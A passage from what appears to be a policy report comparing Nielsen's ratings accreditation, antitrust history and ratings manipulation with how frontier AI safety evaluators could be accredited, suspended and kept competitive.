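Customers asked for more time and more data on how the changes would affect ratings, and Nielsen postponed the changes to 31 August. On 27 May the Media Rating Council called the requests reasonable and left accreditation unchanged, according to its *MRC Releases Nielsen National Big Data + Panel May 2026 Status Update* (2026). The council returned the service to the normal annual audit cycle and kept the 2025 audit open to review the changes.

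The customers had a reasonable argument for postponement, because if a network sells impressions under one method and delivers them under another, the price no longer matches what the two sides agreed. Networks had made a similar request in 2022, when they asked Nielsen to hold back trial ratings based on big data until after the upfront, according to Next TV's *Networks Ask Nielsen to Halt Release of 'Big Data' Numbers Until After* (2022). But because of the postponement, the 2026 upfront used a model and weighting that the MRC had told Nielsen to improve.

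Nielsen scheduled the new model, the new weighting and further adjustments to its universe estimates for 31 August. The MRC had said in May that it planned no more public updates unless its audits required them, so customers outside the MRC had to rely mainly on Nielsen's own data to judge the result. Comparing the ages the new model assigns with the known ages of people in homes that appear in both the panel and the big data would be a better test than looking for a rise in the 25-to-54 figures, which could happen even if the model were wrong.

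The MRC suspended Nielsen in 2021 over an undercount of 2 to 6 percent, but left it accredited in 2026 after reported viewing fell by more than 10 percent. That isn't enough to conclude that the MRC had become more lenient, because the 2021 figure was an estimate of error, whereas some of the 2026 fall may have been genuine. Nielsen also had older problems in 2021, and in 2026 it was carrying out the MRC's demands. Still, when Nielsen's own April plan slipped, the only next step the MRC announced was to accept the delay.

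### Radio in 2026

Nielsen has less to fear from the Media Rating Council (MRC) in radio, where losing accreditation has become fairly routine. It put the accreditation of its radio diary service on hiatus from 23 June to 23 December 2026 while it developed an online alternative to the paper diary. The MRC listed the service as "unaudited and unaccredited" during the hiatus. Nielsen told clients that their ability to trade on its figures "remains completely unchanged", according to MediaPost's *Nielsen Audio Updating Methods, Puts Diary Accreditation On Hiatus* (2026).

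Nielsen had introduced the online diary in April, to about 10 percent of the survey sample, according to Radio Ink's *Nielsen Audio Diary Goes On Six Month MRC Accreditation Hiatus* (2026). In a comment on MediaPost's article, Ed Papazian of the research firm Media Dynamics asked whether Nielsen had validated the new system against meters, which an auditor would normally look into. A hiatus spares Nielsen the cost of auditing a method it is about to change, but it also stops the outside checks just when the method is changing most.

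Seven smaller diary markets had already lost accreditation in 2025. Nielsen responded that its clients "continue to transact on and use" its data, Radio Ink reported.

After audits of the 2011 ratings from Arbitron's portable meters, the MRC withdrew accreditation in five markets, leaving nine of 48 accredited, according to Research Live's *Arbitron's PPM loses accreditation in five markets*. Nielsen later bought Arbitron. By April 2022, the number of accredited markets had grown to 30, but *Media Ratings Council To Monitor Eight PPM Markets For Performance Declines* (Venta, 2022) reported that panels were getting worse in eight of them. The MRC and Nielsen agreed on close monitoring of those eight.

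Baltimore, one of the eight, lost accreditation in September 2026. The other three markets that lost it then, Jacksonville, Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, had not been on the 2022 list. The MRC also denied accreditation to 18 markets that already lacked it. It published the decisions in a memorandum that Jacobson says it issued "quietly" late on a Friday in October.

These decisions could matter outside radio. According to MediaPost's *MRC Revokes, Denies Nearly Two Dozen Nielsen PPM Markets* (2026), Nielsen's meter is now also integral to its estimates of how many people watch television together. But a television advertiser cannot tell from a decision about the Pittsburgh radio panel whether those estimates are sound.

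### Which repairs did the sanction cause?

The suspension can't have caused the most important repair in 2021, because Nielsen resumed home visits in March and the viewing it reported had begun to recover by April, five months before the board voted. Nielsen credited vaccination, and the VAB's complaints may also have helped. Accreditation more plausibly explains changes that the MRC specifically requested.

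| Change by Nielsen | Date | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Resumed home visits | March 2021 | Vaccination and sellers' complaints |
| Rebuilt the panel to more than 40,000 homes | By October 2021 | A target in its contracts; the suspension may have speeded it up |
| Promised better disclosure of variability and checks on broadband-only estimates | By April 2023 | The MRC's conditions for restoration |
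| Held back Amazon's football data | Until the MRC's approval in December 2024 | The wish to keep accreditation |
| Adopted an independent source of universe estimates | February 2026 | The MRC's demand of September 2025 |
| Changed its age model and weighting | Planned for 31 August 2026 | The same demand, on a date that suited customers |

The MRC got several of these changes while the service was accredited and Nielsen wanted to keep it accredited. The threat of suspension may therefore have influenced Nielsen more than suspension itself, although the MRC probably made the threat more credible by carrying it out in 2021.

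Nielsen's response to other losses of accreditation also suggests that it placed some value on being accredited. When the MRC revoked accreditation for 154 television markets that Nielsen measured only with diaries, Nielsen appealed, lost, and submitted the service for a new audit, according to TV Technology's *Nielsen Diary Markets Lose Media Ratings Council Accreditation*. Nielsen could have kept its customers without going to that expense.

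Other changes, such as the 2022 trials of rival measurements and Nielsen's move to big data, have too many possible causes to credit to the MRC. Networks were already exploring alternatives to Nielsen before the suspension, and the undercount would have given them a reason to do so even if the MRC had done nothing. Streaming also made data from set-top boxes and smart televisions more valuable, regardless of Nielsen's accreditation.

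Losing accreditation seems to have affected Nielsen much more than its customers. It helped secure specific technical commitments, sometimes slowly, but it didn't persuade many buyers to stop using the ratings. The radio meters fit this pattern. The number of accredited markets more than tripled in about a decade, which suggests Nielsen did real work on the panels, but it kept selling the figures in markets that failed.

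### Suspending an AI evaluator

Advertisers could keep using Nielsen's figures because no law stopped them. Suspending an AI evaluator would be much more disruptive if the law required developers to get an accredited evaluator's approval. Nielsen's national service went 19 months without accreditation. Suppose the evaluator that did most of the six-monthly assessments required by the proposed FRONTIER AI Act lost its licence for that long. If no other evaluator could take over, each of its clients would miss at least three assessments, and the government would have to block those developers' releases, waive the requirement, or accept work from an evaluator it had just found unfit.

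An official facing that choice would be tempted not to suspend the evaluator. A law could make suspension more practical by requiring a second qualified evaluator for any assessment that a release depends on. The second evaluator would need regular work, perhaps repeating some of the tests, because an evaluator that has never had access to a developer's systems can't take over in a week. This would cost more, but it would also show whether two evaluators get the same result.

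A narrow suspension, like the MRC's market-by-market decisions in radio, would cause less disruption. An AI oversight body could stop an evaluator from running cybersecurity tests but let it continue running biological ones, if the fault is in the cybersecurity tests and not in the evaluator's honesty or record-keeping.

The rules should also specify what happens to results the evaluator has already issued. Suppose a developer may release a model if it completes fewer than 20 percent of a set of dangerous tasks, and a fault in the evaluator's software has lowered scores by up to 6 percentage points. A model that scored 16 percent may be above the limit and needs a prompt retest, while one that scored 5 percent can wait. To decide which models to retest first, the oversight body needs an estimate of the error for every affected period. The estimate the MRC published in May 2021 covered only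 the worst month.

Developers will sometimes have good reasons to ask for a delay in fixing a test, as Nielsen's customers did in 2026. A new method introduced days before a release could make the results hard to interpret. But a flawed safety test can endanger people who had no part in the decision, whereas an upfront advertising deal based on a flawed rating mostly moves money between companies. If the oversight body allows a delay, it could restrict the release until the repaired test is ready, and it should publish the fault when it demands the repair instead of six months later.

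The accreditor would also have to look for errors itself, because developers, unlike the networks in 2021, would have little reason to complain about tests that made their models look too safe.

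## Why does one ratings firm tend to dominate, and will one AI evaluator?

Most of Nielsen's customers kept using its ratings after the 2021 suspension because no other firm's figures could replace them. Rivals have been trying to displace Nielsen since the 1980s, some with newer technology than it had. They struggled partly because Nielsen had a head start and partly because advertising is easier to trade on one set of figures than on two, even when both are equally good.

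### The pull towards one number

Suppose two programmes each have 10 million viewers. One ratings service reports 9 million for the first and 11 million for the second, and a rival service reports the reverse. Both report the correct total of 20 million. A network that can choose between the services will use the higher figure for each programme and charge for 22 million viewers. An advertiser with the same freedom would use the lower figures and pay for 18 million. Either service would settle the dispute if both sides agreed in advance to use it.

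The gap between two services varies from programme to programme, so no single conversion factor removes it. A steady gap would cause much less trouble. If one service always reported 10 percent more viewers than the other, advertisers could offer about 9 percent less per viewer and pay the same total.

Nielsen's chief executive, David Kenny, made a similar case in AdExchanger's *Nielsen And VideoAmp Don't Agree On Much* in early 2022. He said that multiple currencies mean multiple standards and make advertising agencies' work harder. Nielsen would gain from a single standard, but Ross McCray, the founder of its competitor VideoAmp, also predicted that there would be only one clear leader, with several firms surviving.

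A second pressure toward a single firm is that a panel costs roughly the same to run whether ten customers use it or a thousand. If customers pay for two panels of 20,000 homes instead of one of 40,000, each panel's sampling error is about 41 percent larger (a factor of √2). They do gain an independent check, which could expose a bias that would go unnoticed with a single panel. But everybody benefits from that check whether or not they pay for it, so each customer would rather somebody else paid.

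Two services can still coexist for a long time. According to *Sunbeam Television Corp. v. Nielsen Media Research, Inc.* (Hill, 2013), an appeals court opinion, Nielsen and Arbitron both sold local television ratings between 1978 and 1989, and 60 to 80 percent of customers bought both. Arbitron left television in 1993 to concentrate on radio, and Nielsen has had the market almost to itself since.

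By the 2000s, customers who wanted a rival service said they couldn't afford one or couldn't justify the expense. In the same case, *Sunbeam Television Corp. v. Nielsen Media Research, Inc*, the trial judge, Huck (2011), quotes evidence from two of them. Patrick Mullen said Tribune, which paid Nielsen more than $17 million, could not pay a newcomer even a fraction of that while still paying Nielsen. David Poltrack, CBS's head of research, said the network could find the money, but he would have had to show management more than $50 million in extra profit and couldn't imagine doing so.

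Nielsen's contracts made customers more likely to pay for two ratings services at once, because they had to return Nielsen's past ratings when they stopped subscribing. A station that dropped Nielsen for a new service would have no earlier figures to compare with its new ones for a year, and would have to negotiate with advertisers without a track record. To avoid this, it could pay both firms for that year.

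### Why entrants run out of money

Long contracts that expire at different times make the early years expensive for an entrant. Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on ratings under five-year contracts, and a panel costs $40 million a year to run. If the contracts expire evenly, $20 million of business comes up for renewal each year. An entrant that wins half of the renewals each year takes in $10 million in the first year, $20 million in the second and $30 million in the third. It loses $60 million over those three years before its revenue covers the year's costs in the fourth. If every contract expired at once and the entrant won half, it would make a profit in its first year.

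It is also optimistic to assume that a new firm would win half the market, because each customer wants the service that the others will use. A new rating is of little use to a station if its advertisers have never heard of it.

AGB, a British firm that entered the market in the 1980s, lost its main selling point when Nielsen introduced its own people meter. In the 1990s Metzger's firm tested a rival system called SMART in Philadelphia. The networks supported the test, but he couldn't raise the money for a national service. Customers had good reason to pay for a test even if they never meant to switch, because a credible rival could push Nielsen to improve.

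A Florida startup called erinMedia planned to avoid the cost of a panel by producing ratings from the set-top boxes that cable companies had already installed. It hoped to raise up to $25 million through the venture capital firm Spark Capital. On 21 February 2007, Nielsen announced a unit that would process the same kind of data. Spark then told erinMedia that the funding would not go through as proposed, according to Next TV's *ErinMedia Pulls Back From TV Ratings*. The startup laid off most of its staff.

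Frank Maggio, erinMedia's founder, blamed Nielsen's announcement. Nielsen denied timing it to hurt him and said the unit combined work it had been doing for years. Both could be right, because an announcement by a dominant firm can frighten investors whatever the motive. A more basic problem was that erinMedia couldn't produce ratings without the cable companies' data, and Huck found no dispute that it had failed to obtain that data.

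### What antitrust law did

Having a monopoly isn't illegal in the United States, and a firm may win one by having the better product. The courts ask whether the firm used unlawful means to get or keep it. Customers, a rival and a regulator raised that question about Nielsen in three cases and over one merger, with very different results.

erinMedia had sued Nielsen in June 2005. It said that Nielsen's contracts ran for about four to seven years and ended at different times, so that no newcomer could win enough customers at once. About a week later Nielsen extended its contract with Time Warner, as MediaPost's *Facing 'Staggered' Contract Suit, Nielsen Extends 'Landmark' Contract With Time Warner* reported. A federal judge let erinMedia's claim proceed but dismissed one by Maggio's television channel, ReacTV.

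erinMedia and Nielsen settled their antitrust suit in 2008 on confidential terms. Maggio had sought up to $591 million, which the law would have tripled to nearly $1.8 billion. MediaPost's *erinMedia Settles Antitrust Suit With Nielsen, Terms Remain Confidential* concluded that Maggio had not won changes to Nielsen's contracts with the networks. The settlement also sealed testimony by network and Nielsen executives, so other possible entrants learned little from three years of litigation.

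**Sunbeam v. Nielsen.** Sunbeam, which owned a Fox station in Miami, sued Nielsen as a customer. When Nielsen introduced local people meters there in October 2008, some of the station's ratings fell by as much as half. Sunbeam said it was losing $1 million a month in advertising revenue and argued that Nielsen could impose a bad product only because it had shut out rivals.

The evidence on contracts was fairly strong. A Nielsen plan for 2004 to 2006 listed staggered renewals as a strategy for winning and keeping clients. Nielsen said it staggered its largest contracts because negotiating several at once would be too much work. Huck thought a jury could reasonably conclude that the aim was to exclude competitors. The sides also disagreed about how much of the Miami market a newcomer could have reached. Sunbeam said staggering had kept 88 percent of it out of reach in the two years before the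 launch. Nielsen said contracts worth 65 percent of it had come open over about three years. Because the figures cover different periods, both could be roughly correct.

Sunbeam's evidence about the meters was weaker. Huck wrote that none of its witnesses would testify that the new meters were worse than the old system, although he also quoted Metzger's testimony that the old system reflected the total audience more accurately. Nielsen argued that Sunbeam just wanted its old ratings back, not a new ratings firm.

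In the end, neither point decided the case. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, ruled in 2013 that a customer must identify a competitor that was willing and able to enter the market and would have done so without the monopolist's conduct. Sunbeam named three:

- ADcom measured cable viewing and had never intended to measure the whole television audience.
- erinMedia may have been willing, but it lacked the cable data, and Sunbeam had no good evidence that Nielsen was the reason.
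- Arbitron may have been able, but it had shown no definite intention of returning to television.

Sunbeam therefore had no standing to sue, and the courts never decided whether Nielsen's contracts were lawful. The rule stops a station from turning every ratings loss into an antitrust case, but it works badly where barriers to entry are high. The appeals court wanted signs that a rival had prepared to enter, such as cash flow estimates, and a sensible company may never prepare to enter a market it expects to be closed. Huck recognised this problem and wrote that a rival need not be on the brink of entry, but Sunbeam still couldn't find one close enough to entering.

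In December 2012 Nielsen agreed to buy Arbitron for about $1.26 billion. The FTC was concerned that the merger could reduce competition in national audience measurement across television, online and other platforms, a service neither firm yet sold. In September 2013 it let the merger proceed on condition that Nielsen sell and license the relevant Arbitron technology to an approved buyer for at least eight years. Nielsen also had to give the buyer technical help and remove obstacles to its hiring key Arbitron staff. The FTC later approved comScore as the buyer.

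Commissioner Joshua Wright voted against the order. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Joshua D. Wright* (2013), he argued that nobody could reliably predict competition in a market that did not exist. The agency did not know whether either firm could build the service alone, or what customers would want from it. He also warned that companies will accept such conditions when the conditions cost little compared with the deal, so the parties' consent is not evidence that the conditions help consumers.

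Wright had a point about the uncertainty, but waiting for the market to develop would have meant acting after Nielsen owned its most likely competitor. The remedy gave comScore technology, but it could not make buyers and sellers agree to trade on comScore's numbers, which an entrant also needs. Nielsen kept Arbitron's dominant radio business, which led to the next big case.

**Cumulus v. Nielsen.** Cumulus owns 395 radio stations and a national network, Westwood One. It needs national ratings to sell network advertising and local ratings to sell time on its stations. Nielsen is the only supplier of national radio ratings. Cumulus wanted to switch to a cheaper competitor, Eastlan, in some of the local markets that Eastlan covers.

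The Second Circuit's *Cumulus Media New Holdings Inc. v. The Nielsen Co. (US), LLC* (2026) describes how Nielsen's 2024 "Network Policy" made it harder for radio networks to drop its local ratings. If a network owned a station in a market but didn't buy Nielsen's local ratings there, Nielsen would remove that market from the network's copy of the national report. Nielsen itself compared the result to Swiss cheese. Cumulus's copy would have lacked markets including New York, Los Angeles and San Francisco. The policy applied to only 12 customers, but these included the three largest radio companies.

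Nielsen said it wanted to stop networks from passing local data to their stations without paying. The trial judge, Jeannette Vargas, found that justification unsupported and pretextual. After Cumulus threatened to sue, Nielsen offered to sell it the full national report alone, at about ten times what Cumulus had been paying. The judge treated that price as another way of forcing Cumulus to buy the local data. If, for example, the report had cost $1 million under the old contract and still cost about that much in a bundle, buying it alone would add $9 million. Cumulus would then have to save more than $9 million by switching local markets to Eastlan for the switch to make sense.

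Vargas issued a preliminary injunction on 30 December 2025 barring Nielsen from enforcing the policy or charging a "commercially unreasonable rate" for the national report. The appeals court suspended the order in February 2026, upheld it in July and let it take effect again in August, even though Cumulus had filed for bankruptcy in March. These rulings concern who is likely to win and do not settle the whole case.

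Nielsen and Cumulus then fought over what the injunction required. In September Vargas set the terms and price of a sale, with a fine of $50,000 a day for not complying, but the appeals court paused that order too (Coats, 2026, *Nielsen Wins New Stay Over Cumulus With Big-Dollar Penalty at Stake*). Nielsen also appealed to the Supreme Court, arguing in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that a firm that sells products both separately and together, at prices nobody says are below cost, should not be liable just because a judge finds the separate price too high. The justices scheduled the petition for their conference on 13 November 2026 (Coats, 2026, *Supreme Court to Consider Nielsen’s Antitrust Appeal*).

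Cumulus got further in court against Nielsen than Sunbeam did, partly because Eastlan already existed. A court could identify the competitor that was losing business and stop the conduct that caused the loss. But the remedy left Nielsen as the only source of national radio ratings and involved a judge in setting its prices. Antitrust law has been more useful for stopping Nielsen from extending its monopoly than for giving customers an alternative.

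### Choosing the monopolist by contract

If customers are going to use one service anyway, they can choose it together and put the work out to tender. A joint industry committee does this on behalf of buyers and sellers. Firms then compete for the whole market every few years, whereas an entrant in the American market has to win customers from the incumbent one at a time.

Britain has used this system for television since 1981. The BBC and the commercial broadcaster ITV had relied on separate audience figures, and they set up a joint body, now called Barb, to provide one set. Its owners include the main broadcasters and the trade body for advertising agencies. Barb specifies the measurement, hires research companies for different parts of the work and charges users for the results.

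The contract addresses several difficulties that defeated American entrants. A bidder knows before it builds a panel that the industry will use its figures. Customers don't have to pay two firms for a year to find out whether the new one works. If the contract gives the committee ownership of past data, a contractor that is replaced can't take the data with it.

The tender doesn't remove all of the incumbent's advantages, because the incumbent knows the real costs and already has trained staff and a working panel. Customers also have no competing service to check the official one against, and broadcasters that pay most of the bill may have most of the influence. If the committee chooses a bad method, everyone has to use it until the contract ends or the members agree to change it.

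The American committee that media companies formed in 2023 has the same name but nearly the opposite purpose. It certifies several services so that networks and agencies can buy and sell advertising using alternatives to Nielsen. In September 2023 it conditionally certified Comscore, iSpot and VideoAmp. MediaPost's *The MRC Vs. The JIC*, a commentary published a month later, pointed out that the committee's leader, OpenAP, was a for-profit company that was owned by television networks and sold advertising and measurement products. The committee included agencies but no advertisers.

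The commentary argued that the committee bypassed the MRC and broke an agreement with Congress. The claim about Congress is weak, because the House committee endorsed an audit body that broadcasters had already created and did not give it a monopoly on approving ratings. The conflict of interest is a better objection. A new service might inflate its figures slightly above Nielsen's to please the networks that pay most of the bill, and a committee led by those networks would have less reason to object than an MRC audit committee that includes advertisers.

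Members of the new committee described it as a stopgap. In AdExchanger's *The TV Industry Wants Accreditation. But Does It Want The MRC?*, an executive at the agency Dentsu said the MRC's process was more thorough, while one at Omnicom said agencies couldn't wait for that process to finish before testing new services. The committee also wanted the services it certified to be pursuing MRC accreditation. VideoAmp withdrew from its MRC audit in 2026, which shows how easily a stopgap can last longer than planned.

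Ed Papazian, a media researcher, commented on the MediaPost piece that none of the certified services would become a true currency and that the main deals would most likely still use Nielsen. Judging by the large agencies that renewed with Nielsen in 2025, he has been largely right so far. Certification can show that a service is fit to use, but a customer still has to find someone willing to trade on its ratings.

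### Does accreditation protect the incumbent?

Scott McKinley, who runs the data validation company Truthset, told a 2023 industry conference that the MRC was helping incumbents with "enormous pocketbooks" and inadvertently stopping innovation. AdExchanger estimated that an average audit costs $100,000 to $200,000, and that an audit of a complex new television service costs perhaps close to $1 million. Ivie replied that the MRC tries to work out financial arrangements with small firms.

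The audit fee alone probably doesn't keep many serious entrants out of television ratings. Even a $1 million fee would be only 4 percent of the $25 million that erinMedia hoped to raise, and a national panel costs far more. The fee could matter more to a small firm with one narrow product, which would have to pay for an audit every year.

Delay is a bigger obstacle. An entrant has to pay its staff and maintain its data while it fixes what the auditors find, and during that time Nielsen can advertise an accredited service and the entrant can't. Networks tried more rival services while Nielsen's accreditation was suspended, though Nielsen's undercount of viewers had also given them a reason to.

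McCray saw accreditation as useful to entrants, saying in early 2022 that accredited firms spend less time answering potential customers' questions about their methods and that the process filters out weak competitors. In the meantime, VideoAmp let clients inspect its source code. Source code can show how a firm calculates a number, but a client still needs the underlying data to judge whether the people measured represent the audience.

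Less evidence supports a former Nielsen employee's anonymous charge, made to AdExchanger, that the MRC is in Nielsen's back pocket. In August 2023 the MRC arranged a fast-track vote on adding Amazon's streaming data to Nielsen's ratings. The meeting ended without a vote when it became clear that the members would probably reject the plan. Programmers complained that Nielsen had not offered them similar arrangements, and agencies didn't want to pay more for inflated ratings. Nielsen may have received unusually quick attention, but it didn't get the approval it wanted.

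Accreditation seems to entrench an incumbent most when customers require it and only one firm has it. An oversight body could reduce that advantage by giving new services a provisional status, provided it states which parts of the service it has checked and when the status expires. Cheaper audits for small firms would also help, but an entrant with a perfect audit would still face long contracts and customers who want to use what everybody else uses.

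### The common yardsticks in AI

AI has a few widely quoted measurements but nothing like a currency. Two of the best known are Arena's rankings and METR's estimates of how long a task a model can complete.

Arena shows users answers from two unnamed models and asks which they prefer. It turns the votes into scores, and the difference between two scores gives the expected share of votes. If model A scores *d* points more than model B, the expected share of decided votes for A is

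1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64 percent of the time. Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a venture-backed company in 2025. Like a currency, a popular voting site is partly self-reinforcing, because more voters make the scores more precise and developers want their models where the voters are. But users may prefer a confident but wrong answer, so the ranking provides little evidence about safety.

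METR, an AI evaluator that relies on donations, fits a curve relating a model's chance of completing a task to the time skilled people need for it, then reports the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. The estimates interest policymakers because they put models from different years on one scale. A rival would need to test older models on its own tasks to show the same trend, and some of those models may no longer be available. This gives METR an advantage similar to the one Nielsen gets from its historical ratings.

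AI test results don't determine payments the way audience ratings do, so nobody has to renegotiate a contract if two tests disagree. A developer can publish ten results, and a customer can read them all and choose the model that suits its work.

### How many evaluators can test frontier models?

Far fewer organisations can test an unreleased frontier model with internal access than can run a public benchmark. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 announcements name six outside organisations between them, and the British and American government institutes bring the total to eight. That count leaves out organisations that have tested models under other arrangements, and any that have the skills but lack the access.

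Developers have fewer evaluators to choose from for any one kind of risk. SecureBio works on biological threats, while Apollo Research looks for models that subvert oversight, and neither could quickly take over the other's work. METR comes closest to being a common supplier. It is the only one of the six that both developers named, and four developers took part in its risk report.

International testing is similarly concentrated. Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises by a network of ten government AI institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 exercise and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published records don't indicate that it ran a model. In the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing,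 data or model access never achieved more than partial independence. A list of participants can therefore overstate the supply of evaluators.

The forces that favoured one ratings firm are only partly present here.

| Force | Audience ratings | AI evaluation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A shared number for trading | Strong, because prices depend on it | Weak, unless a law or contract names one test |
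| Fixed costs | A large panel | Tasks, computing, security and specialist staff |
| Value of past results | High, for comparing seasons | High for tracking trends, but tasks wear out |
| Long contracts | Common, often for several years | Limited so far; OpenAI's pilots with Apollo Research and Transluce last four months and six weeks |
| Control of an essential input | Nielsen controls its past ratings | Developers control access to their models |

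An evaluator's tasks stop being useful when models can solve nearly all of them or when the answers leak into training data. The evaluator then has to build new tasks, and a newcomer may be able to build them just as well. Nielsen also replaces the homes in its panel, but it can choose similar homes and continue the same measurement.

A second opinion is also more useful in safety testing than in advertising. When two audience ratings conflict, buyers and sellers argue about the price, but a dangerous fault is real even if only one evaluator finds it. If each of two evaluators has an independent 60 percent chance of finding the fault, at least one will find it 84 percent of the time. The gain is smaller if both use the same tasks and software, because they will tend to miss the same faults. There is no gain if the developer can publish only the more favourable report, much as the network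 in the first example sold each programme on the higher figure.

One evaluator is therefore unlikely to dominate the whole field through market forces alone. A few specialists, each with little competition in its own area, seem more likely. Legislators or developers could still create a single dominant evaluator by accident. If a law allowed a release only when a model passed one evaluator's test, every developer would need that test, even if it was a poor one. A licence with expensive requirements could leave only one or two qualified firms. Developers might also prefer to give one trusted evaluator deep access, because clearing and training a second evaluator's staff takes time and increases the risk of leaks.

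Barb's example suggests how AI evaluation could have a common yardstick without depending permanently on one evaluator. A public or jointly governed body could commission the tasks, keep the past results, let several evaluators run the tests, and regularly put the maintenance of the tests out to tender. It would need its own computing budget and agreements for access to models, or the developers and the best-equipped evaluators would still decide what anyone could test. It should also pay for some work outside the common tests, because a fault in those tests would otherwise affect every evaluator's results.

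## Does accreditation stop companies from gaming the measurement?

Accreditation stops some gaming, but an accreditor such as the MRC has power over the ratings firm and very little over the companies the firm measures. For example, an auditor can check that the firm keeps its panel members' names secret, but can't stop a station from giving away a Rolls-Royce in the weeks when the firm is counting viewers.

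A company can change its behaviour while someone is measuring it, or it can tamper with the sample. The measurer can also fail to notice that some of what it counts is fake. A defence against one of these problems often does little about the others.

### Stunts in ratings periods

For decades, ratings firms measured most local American television audiences only in February, May, July and November. Stations set their advertising prices from these "sweeps", so they saved their most attractive programmes for those months and added contests. The Los Angeles Times' *Boosting Audiences* reports that in November 1986 the Milwaukee station WITI offered $1 million in prizes, including a Rolls-Royce, and broadcast the contest questions during its evening programmes. A small rival, WVTV, asked families in the ratings samples to remember its call letters when they filled in their diaries. WVTV's manager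 later threatened to broadcast the answers if WITI held another contest, and he said this kept WITI from holding one.

A contest attracts real viewers, so the rating can be accurate for the sweeps and still mislead advertisers about the rest of the year. Suppose a newscast normally has a rating of 10, and a contest lifts it to 13 for four weeks of a 13-week quarter. The average for the quarter is 10.9, so advertisers who pay for a 13 get 16 percent fewer viewers than they paid for. A rise of that size is realistic. Pittsburgh newscasts with contests gained as much as 30 percent, a difference that became apparent when Nielsen installed overnight meters there in 1995, according to Next TV's *Station to Station* column.

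A station that appeals to the homes in the ratings sample distorts even the current month's ratings. In May 1987 the Los Angeles station KABC ran an eight-part series about families in Nielsen's sample, who had more reason than anyone else to watch it. If 3 percent of sample homes switch to a station for such a series and hardly anyone else does, the station's rating rises by 3 points though its real audience barely changes.

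Nielsen cancelled some of KABC's ratings for that month. Arbitron kept its ratings for the station and added a note to its ratings book, the usual penalty. Nielsen's written guidelines called for at least a note for any contest that required viewing, according to Next TV's *WFSB Contest Angers Competition*. Nielsen could delete a station's ratings in extreme cases, and did so to KZTV in Corpus Christi, Texas, after the station ran promotional spots that mentioned Nielsen ratings and viewing diaries.

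These penalties were too weak to deter much. A Minneapolis station executive told the Los Angeles Times that the notes had a "negligible" effect, because advertisers still used the ratings to buy airtime. Complaints to Arbitron had risen 70 percent in four years, to 206 in 1986. The ratings firms had reasons to be lenient, since stations paid their fees and could sue over deleted ratings.

The FCC requires stations to disclose a contest's terms and run it substantially as advertised. These rules protect contestants, but a contest that follows them can still inflate a station's rating.

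Year-round measurement is a better remedy because the contest then affects only four of the 13 weeks measured. In 1987, though, the ratings firms could afford year-round meters only in the largest markets.

### Paying the panel

India's television ratings come from the Broadcast Audience Research Council (BARC), an industry body that records what a panel of households watches. In October 2020 Mumbai police alleged that three channels, Republic TV, Fakt Marathi and Box Cinema, had paid panel households to keep their televisions tuned to those channels. The police put the payments at 400 to 500 rupees a month, according to Newslaundry's *Mumbai police to question Republic TV over manipulation of TRPs* (2020).

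Mumbai's police chief, Param Bir Singh, said that some homes had agreed to leave the television on even when nobody was in. He said the case began with a complaint from Hansa, a contractor that dealt with panel homes for BARC, according to NDTV's *Viewers Told Us They Were Paid To Watch* (2020). BARC had supplied evidence of suspicious viewing patterns. The Quint's *Mumbai Police Say Republic TV Involved in TRP Scam; Arnab Responds* reports that Singh also pointed to poor households that spoke no English but watched only English channels.

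Republic TV denied the charges. Its editor, Arnab Goswami, said Singh was retaliating for the channel's criticism of the police in another investigation.

The alleged scheme was cheap. According to police papers described in Newslaundry's *TRP scam* (2020), a middleman received 20,000 rupees a month to recruit eight to ten homes, and could keep whatever he didn't pay them. Paying ten homes 500 rupees each would have cost him 5,000.

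Small channels have the most to gain from bribing panel homes. Suppose a city has 1,000 panel homes and five of them watch a news channel. Bribing five more doubles its rating. The same five homes would add only 2.5 percent to the rating of an entertainment channel that 200 homes already watch.

BARC stopped publishing ratings for individual news channels that October and didn't resume until 17 March 2022, 17 months later. The government had told it in January to resume immediately, according to Newslaundry's *Suspended since TRP case, BARC to resume news ratings next month* (2022). BARC India (2022) announced that it would report news audiences only as four-week rolling averages. Averaging makes small channels' ratings less erratic and cuts the effect of a one-week bribe to a quarter, but it does almost nothing about bribes paid month after month, which the police had alleged.

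The police case ended without a verdict. Police named Goswami in a supplementary charge sheet in June 2021, but India's Enforcement Directorate, which investigates financial crime, told a court in 2022 that it had found no evidence against Republic TV, Scroll.in reported. The state government later decided to drop the prosecution, and a court allowed this in March 2024. Prosecutors said no victims had come forward and that the police didn't expect convictions, according to ThePrint's *Court allows Mumbai police to withdraw `fake TRP' case*.

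An accreditor could have required BARC to keep the panel secret, but secrecy is difficult when somebody has to visit the homes. Nielsen's field staff gave investigators the names of panel families in the 1960s, and Mumbai police alleged that confidential panel data had reached channels through Hansa. A ratings firm can limit the damage by dividing the list of homes among its field workers. If each worker knows only 20 homes in a panel of 1,000, one corrupt worker can expose no more than 2 percent of the panel.

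Withholding ratings also punishes channels that did nothing wrong. Indian broadcasters have faced a wider suspension since July 2026, when the government told BARC to stop issuing ratings in any genre, as the newspaper Madhyamam reported. In September they were asking for the ratings to resume, according to Business Standard's *Broadcasters want Barc ratings back* (2026).

### Bots that count as people

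Online advertisers pay by the impression, but some impressions come from bots, programs that visit websites automatically. Verification companies can flag a bot before an advertiser bids for the space, or remove the impression from the count after the ad has appeared.

In March 2025 Adalytics, which sells its own advertising analysis, published a test of these services, *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*. The test used records of visits by three bots to more than two million websites over more than seven years, so every advertisement in the data had reached a bot. Adalytics then searched the advertisements' code for signs of which verification services the advertisers used.

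Adalytics found that advertisements from thousands of brands had reached bots. The US Navy's advertisements, for example, had reached bots in Google's data centres, even though the advertisements' code referred to bot avoidance by DoubleVerify. Adalytics also found that a tool from Integral Ad Science (IAS) labelled openly declared bots as human 17 percent of the time and undeclared bots as human 77 percent of the time.

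Those two percentages are weak evidence about accredited services, because the MRC had not accredited the IAS tool. The MRC explained in *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) that it had accredited DoubleVerify, IAS and a third company, HUMAN, for removing bots from the count afterwards. It had also accredited DoubleVerify and HUMAN for detecting bots before bidding, but the companies that buy and sell the ad space decide whether to act on the warnings.

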